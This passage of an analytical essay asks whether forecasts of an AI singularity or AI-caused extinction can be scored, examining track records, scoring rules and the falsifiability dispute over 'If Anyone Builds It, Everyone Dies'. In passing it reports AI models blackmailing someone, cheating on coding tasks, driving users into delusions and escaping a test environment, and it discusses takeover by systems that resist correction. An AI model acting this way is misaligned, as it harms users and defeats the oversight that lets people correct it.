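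Five benchmarks would not achieve this, because their errors are related. A company that trains its models on puzzles and exams may raise all five scores without making the models much more useful. Combining a benchmark with an economic statistic, a practical demonstration and the verdict of a named judge would be better, because one mistake is less likely to affect all of them. People who disagree about the singularity should also choose the proxies together, as Kapor and Kurzweil did with their test, so neither side can later say the other picked the easy ones.

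## The argument that singularity predictions can have no track record

People who agree on five proxy questions can score each other's answers. A sceptic can still object that good scores on the proxies don't show that anyone can predict a singularity, and that nothing could show this in advance. The argument has five premises:

1. No prediction of a singularity has come true, so nobody has shown any skill at making them.
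2. A singularity would be unlike anything before it, so skill at predicting other events may not carry over.
3. Forecasters can always move the date.
4. If a singularity kills everyone, nobody will be left to mark the forecasts.
5. Forecasts can change the events they are about.

### No successes so far

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes the first point about AGI, which many people expect to come before a singularity. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check who predicted it well. Most past predictions were also informal and vague, and nobody tracked them systematically. The report rates six signals about the future of AI by how consistent and independent the evidence for them is. It gives a high rating to trends in computing power and investment and a low one to predictions of a specific year, partly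 because those predictions have no track record.

However, someone whose dated prediction has failed does have a track record, and it's a bad one. Several such predictions have failed, including Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much older one. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general "Law of Acceleration". In 1909 he predicted that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

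Failed dates are good evidence against the people who chose them, but much weaker evidence that the predicted event will never happen. Until something happens for the first time, every predicted date that has passed must have been wrong. In 1902, everyone who had predicted an earlier date for the first powered aeroplane flight had been wrong, yet the Wright brothers flew the next year.

### An event without a reference class

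The second premise is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply it to forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but they can estimate how often such impacts happen by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts.

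People have proposed several reference classes for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

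A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another, so we can't simply trust whoever has the better record, as we normally could. Narayanan and Kapoor ask us to imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections shouldn't make us expect aliens. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that someone who is well calibrated about next year's AI test scores may be badly calibrated about when AI will match people's general abilities. There is no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more here.

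Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that many serious risks, including nuclear war, lack a clear reference class. Hickman works for Metaculus, and one of her examples is its question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, and at 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. This example shows that a group can make useful forecasts of an event that seems unique. But it is only weak evidence about forecasts of a singularity, because armies had invaded neighbouring countries many times before and Russia was visibly preparing to do so.

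Hickman's suggestion that we compare forecasters on nearer questions about AI is more convincing. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, we have a reason to doubt their more distant predictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think forecasters who have predicted AI milestones well will probably do well on later milestones, and they disagree with her mainly about how far the skill carries over.

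Whether a track record can support a singularity prediction probably depends on the prediction. If a forecaster's theory of how AI will take over AI research correctly predicted how much of the work AI did in each of the next three years, that would be decent evidence for what the theory implies about the fourth. It would be much weaker evidence for the forecaster's views on whether a superintelligence would be friendly. The blogger titotal makes the same point about deaths in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Extending the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that result would apply to today's technology, and people are worried about what comes later.

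### How many forecasts a test would need

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if skill carried over perfectly, nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that a judge using the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion forecasts for a 95% chance of ranking the better forecaster first. With a rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the judge would need on the order of a hundred million.

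To see why, call the lowest probability that the second forecaster will give $\varepsilon$, here 0.01. The exaggeration affects only a share $\varepsilon$ of the events, and adds roughly $\varepsilon^2$ to the expected Brier score of each, so it changes the average by about $\varepsilon^3$. Luck changes an average over $N$ forecasts by about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For the luck to become smaller than the difference in skill, the judge needs roughly

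$$N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^6} = 10^{12}$$

But the number is this large because the two forecasters in their example answer different questions, few of which are about rare events. If both answered the same questions, their scores on the ordinary ones would cancel out, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true chance below 1%, about 800 would be enough. Gross exaggeration can be detected with even fewer questions. If someone gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens.

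So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". Organisers could detect it by asking many questions about unlikely events. They would still have to assume that someone who is careful about rare floods and bank failures is equally careful about AI, which brings back the problem of whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another.

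### Moving the date

The third premise is that forecasters can escape failure by choosing a later year. This works only if nobody recorded the original forecast. A judge who has it can use the new date as evidence about the forecaster's track record.

Moving the date isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose a forecaster always thinks there is a 50% chance of human-level AI within the next 20 years. In 1970 she names 1990, in 1990 she names 2010, and in 2010 she names 2030. Her view is consistent, since someone waiting for a radioactive atom to decay should reason the same way. But if her probabilities were right, the chance in 1970 of reaching 2010 without human-level AI was 25%, and the chance of reaching 2030 without it was 12.5%. No single missed date would refute her, but someone with a written record of all three forecasts can evaluate them together.

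Sarma and colleagues mention that Kokotajlo moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, and call such revisions a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. They may well be right, but a single postponement doesn't show whether a forecaster is learning or making excuses. It helps that Kokotajlo published both dates, but it would help more if forecasters said in advance what would move their dates earlier or later.

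Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this problem in many people's forecasts. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year given a 50% chance. He counted a survey as one prediction and used the median answer. He also accepted dates for slightly weaker or much stronger AI without adjusting them.

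The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about them. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so the joke isn't true. The second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, fit the data better. They report that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

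That last conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed. She explains in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the main clue was their public dataset, which doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts at all. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blames a misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant, and notes that Grace could find the error only because they had published the data. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues still quote the faulty conclusion as evidence. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report, and people then checked and revised it.)

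The finding about dates should still hold, because the error was about who counted as an expert. Of all 95 predictions, 34 (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala describe the pattern among the experts as weak evidence, which seems right. People who expect AI in 80 years have little reason to publish a prediction, so published predictions may come disproportionately from people who expect it fairly soon. A 1970s survey included far more researchers than had made public predictions by then, and it suggests that most of those surveyed didn't expect human-level AI before 2014.

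Armstrong and Sotala also compared the whole set of predictions with the 15 that had already failed, and found that the failed ones were for dates similarly far in the future. This comparison adds little, because a prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures had to come from the shorter-range predictions.

More recent forecasts have not stayed a fixed number of years ahead. In a large survey led by Grace, AI researchers' median prediction for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The new date may be wrong, but a date that was always being postponed would have moved later.

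### Forecasts that contradict each other

The jump of 13 years in a single year also suggests that the earlier answers weren't very well founded. Judges can look for problems like this long before 2047. In the same survey, the researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, which is 69 years after machines become better than people at every task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because companies need time to adopt machines and customers may prefer people for some jobs, but 69 years is a very long time for that. According to Sarma and colleagues, changing only a question's framing can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, which is harder to defend than the gap between the two dates.

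Probabilities allow a stricter check. Let $C$ be a catastrophe caused by AI, and $A$ a warning event that might come first. A consistent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy

$$P(C) = P(C \mid A)\,P(A) + P(C \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Hickman invents a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, and we can tell without waiting for an attack or a catastrophe. The chance that the attack happens and catastrophe follows is already 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's original estimate for catastrophe of any kind.

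With this check, we can reject some forecasts of unprecedented events without knowing the outcome, which the sceptic's argument seemed to rule out. A forecast can pass and still be wrong, since someone who gives a 90% chance of a singularity next year can be as consistent as someone who gives 1%.

### If nobody is left to mark the forecast

Extinction forecasts can be evaluated only if they fail, though Narayanan and Kapoor say they are "of course impossible to evaluate". If someone predicts that AI will kill everyone by 2040, people alive in 2041 can mark the prediction as wrong, so it is falsifiable in Popper's sense. Nobody could ever mark it as right, because nobody would be alive to do so.

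Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, which makes the record unfair to pessimists. Suppose the chance of extinction really is 10%. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. If humanity dies out, the second forecaster should get a score of 1, but nobody is left to record it. Whenever anyone can compare scores, the forecaster who gave the lowest chance of extinction has the best one, so a good record of predicting survival is almost no evidence of skill.

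Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's answers, can be used without waiting for the outcome. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone who takes part now can start from the medians published after the 2022 tournament and adjust them slightly. Later groups might then agree with each other without having learned anything.

The premise applies only to a fatal singularity, so it doesn't cover Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines. Judges can also partly check a forecast of a fatal singularity in advance, because someone who predicts extinction in 2040 presumably expects AI to become very powerful first.

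### Forecasts that change the outcome

Moore's law is the best-known example of the fifth premise. It began as an observation about computer chips, and the American semiconductor industry then used it to plan research. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with the curve. Sarma and colleagues expect AGI forecasts to have similar effects. Optimistic forecasts may speed up development by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones may slow it by reducing investment or making people complacent.

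A forecast that helps cause its own success can still be scored, and a customer who only wanted to know how fast chips would improve could rely on Moore's law. But the score is then weaker evidence of whether the forecaster understood the technology.

Warnings are harder to score because they can prevent what they predict. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 40% if nobody worries, and that publishing a probability $p$ lowers it to $0.4(1-p)$. A forecaster who publishes 40% makes the true chance 24%, and will look too pessimistic. To be right after publication, the forecaster needs

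$$p = 0.4(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{0.4}{1.4} \approx 29\%$$

In practice, nobody knows the effect of a forecast this exactly. Publishing two conditional forecasts is simpler, one for a world that takes precautions and one for a world that doesn't. Only one of them can be tested, but the forecaster can't blame the precautions if it fails.

### The dispute over "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

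Many of these problems arise in an argument about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained with current methods will develop preferences very different from the ones their makers intended, and that once these systems become more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own aims.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They want it to make testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, but don't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

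Barnett and colleagues argue that the theory has predicted poorly. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that AI with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly. Millions of people use these systems every day in situations that the training data didn't cover. Barnett and colleagues think the theory most naturally predicts that users would catch some of these systems plotting to kill everyone, but this rarely, if ever, happens. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares always say afterwards that the theory was compatible with the new evidence.

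Yudkowsky and Soares do have evidence, which they list in an online appendix to their book. It covers six kinds of bad behaviour, including models that blackmailed someone or cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users into delusions. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and all distinctly human. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but people have done almost everything, so a theory of "human drives" also rules out very little. Both sides would need to say in advance which behaviours count as alien.

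The two sides also disagree about good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same could be said of a coworker who brings biscuits to the office, and that nobody should suspect a plot to poison everyone without specific evidence. Bayes' rule supports a position between the two. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks a certain kind of bad behaviour has a 30% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Seeing the behaviour raises the 50% to 75%, and not seeing it lowers the 50% to about 44%. So a person can consistently treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for the theory and good behaviour as weak evidence against it, but can't dismiss good behaviour entirely.

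Defenders of the book have made at least three replies. The first is that success with weak systems doesn't show what will happen with the first system strong enough to resist correction, since people will get only one try at that. Barnett and colleagues had already objected that there is a wide range between a powerless system and one that can defeat humanity, and that people will be able to find and fix problems along the way.

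On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Barnett and colleagues' essay also appeared, another defender objected to counting only empirical evidence. The objection is right but incomplete. An engineer can show that a bridge will collapse without building it, but does so using theories that people have tested on other bridges. Barnett and colleagues deny that Yudkowsky and Soares have anything comparable.

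When Barnett made a similar complaint in an earlier online discussion, someone defending the warnings about AGI replied that whether a prediction can be tested depends on whom you are arguing with. The defender said that people who warned about AGI had made many predictions that could have failed, and that these set them apart from people who thought AGI was impossible in our lifetimes or would remain a mere tool. But people who expected powerful, independent AI to be harmless made the same predictions about everything before the final outcome. Earlier events therefore can't decide between those two views, and the optimists are as hard to refute as the pessimists.

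A critic objected that a theory can be empty regardless of what it is compared with. "The sky is green" and "the sky isn't green" can each turn out to be false, but "the sky may or may not be green" can't. The objection and the view it answers are both right, because they use "testing" in different senses. Popper asked whether a single claim could fail, while Bayes' rule compares two claims. If both claims give the same probability to everything people observe, the observations don't favor either one.

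Barnett and colleagues should therefore meet their own standard. They expect people to notice problems and correct them in time, and they could say what evidence would show that people are failing to do so. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares could have cited it as a case of AI pursuing aims that nobody intended, and Barnett and colleagues could have cited it as an early problem that people can fix. If each side had predicted in 2025 whether such incidents would become more or less common as models improved, we would learn something about who was right from what happened in the following years.

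### Beliefs about history

Fisher and Severini think that the disagreement goes deeper than missing data. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Both camps have to answer three questions that, according to them, aren't open to scientific proof:

- Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell?
- How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
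- Will technological development accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

They trace the transformationalists' answers from Adams through Vinge and Kurzweil to the heads of today's AI companies, and suspect that surveys of experts partly reflect this tradition. Bostrom, for example, relied on surveys with a response rate of only 31%, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey organisers had run. If these experts had all absorbed the same ideas, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

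The sceptics' forecasts have not been much more accurate. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth in any competitive field eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

Modis's mistake also suggests that the third question is easier to answer than Fisher and Severini think. Nobody can prove that growth will accelerate for ever or that it will stop, but people can make forecasts from either belief and see which ones fail. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If AI reversed that trend, economists could measure the change. The first question matters less than it seems, because a forecast about what machines will do can be right even if philosophers never agree that the machines are intelligent.

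Their warning about inevitability is more convincing. Vinge argued that competition would drive people to build superintelligent machines because the winner would gain so much. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A company's prediction that AGI is coming can therefore be partly a statement of its own plans. It may still be accurate, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as an independent estimate.

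### Meaningless, impossible to score, or unproven

People draw three different conclusions from this. The most extreme is that such predictions are meaningless. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe with John Graunt's 1662 calculation that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before age six. Anyone with the same parish records could check Graunt's figure, but no such records exist for AI.

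That is a good reason to trust Graunt's number more, but the other number still has meaning, because "AI will kill everyone by 2040" describes something that either will or won't happen. Popper proposed falsifiability as a test of whether a claim is scientific, not of whether it means anything. Armstrong and Sotala look for verifiable predictions, but say they aren't arguing that only those have meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on probabilities that nobody can justify, but they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability.

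The more moderate claim that nobody can score these predictions holds only for a singularity with no date or definition, and for an extinction that actually happens. A dated prediction of an event that people would survive can be scored if its author says what would count. Vinge's range ends in 2030, and a judge with an agreed definition could score his prediction then.

The best-supported conclusion is that neither the people who make these predictions nor the people who confidently reject them have yet earned trust through their record. Someone who says every year that there will be no singularity has been right so far, but someone who said the same about aeroplanes was also right every year until 1903. The lack of a track record is therefore not a reason to assume that a singularity is unlikely.

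Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because governments should have to justify limits on people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding policy, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. This is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and Hickman reasonably asks how large the increase would be.

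Where nobody has a track record, readers have to judge a forecast by the reasons behind it, and they can learn little about those reasons from a single probability. One expert may say 5% after studying the subject for years, while another picks 5% because the question seems unanswerable, and a policymaker needs to know the difference. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a probability.
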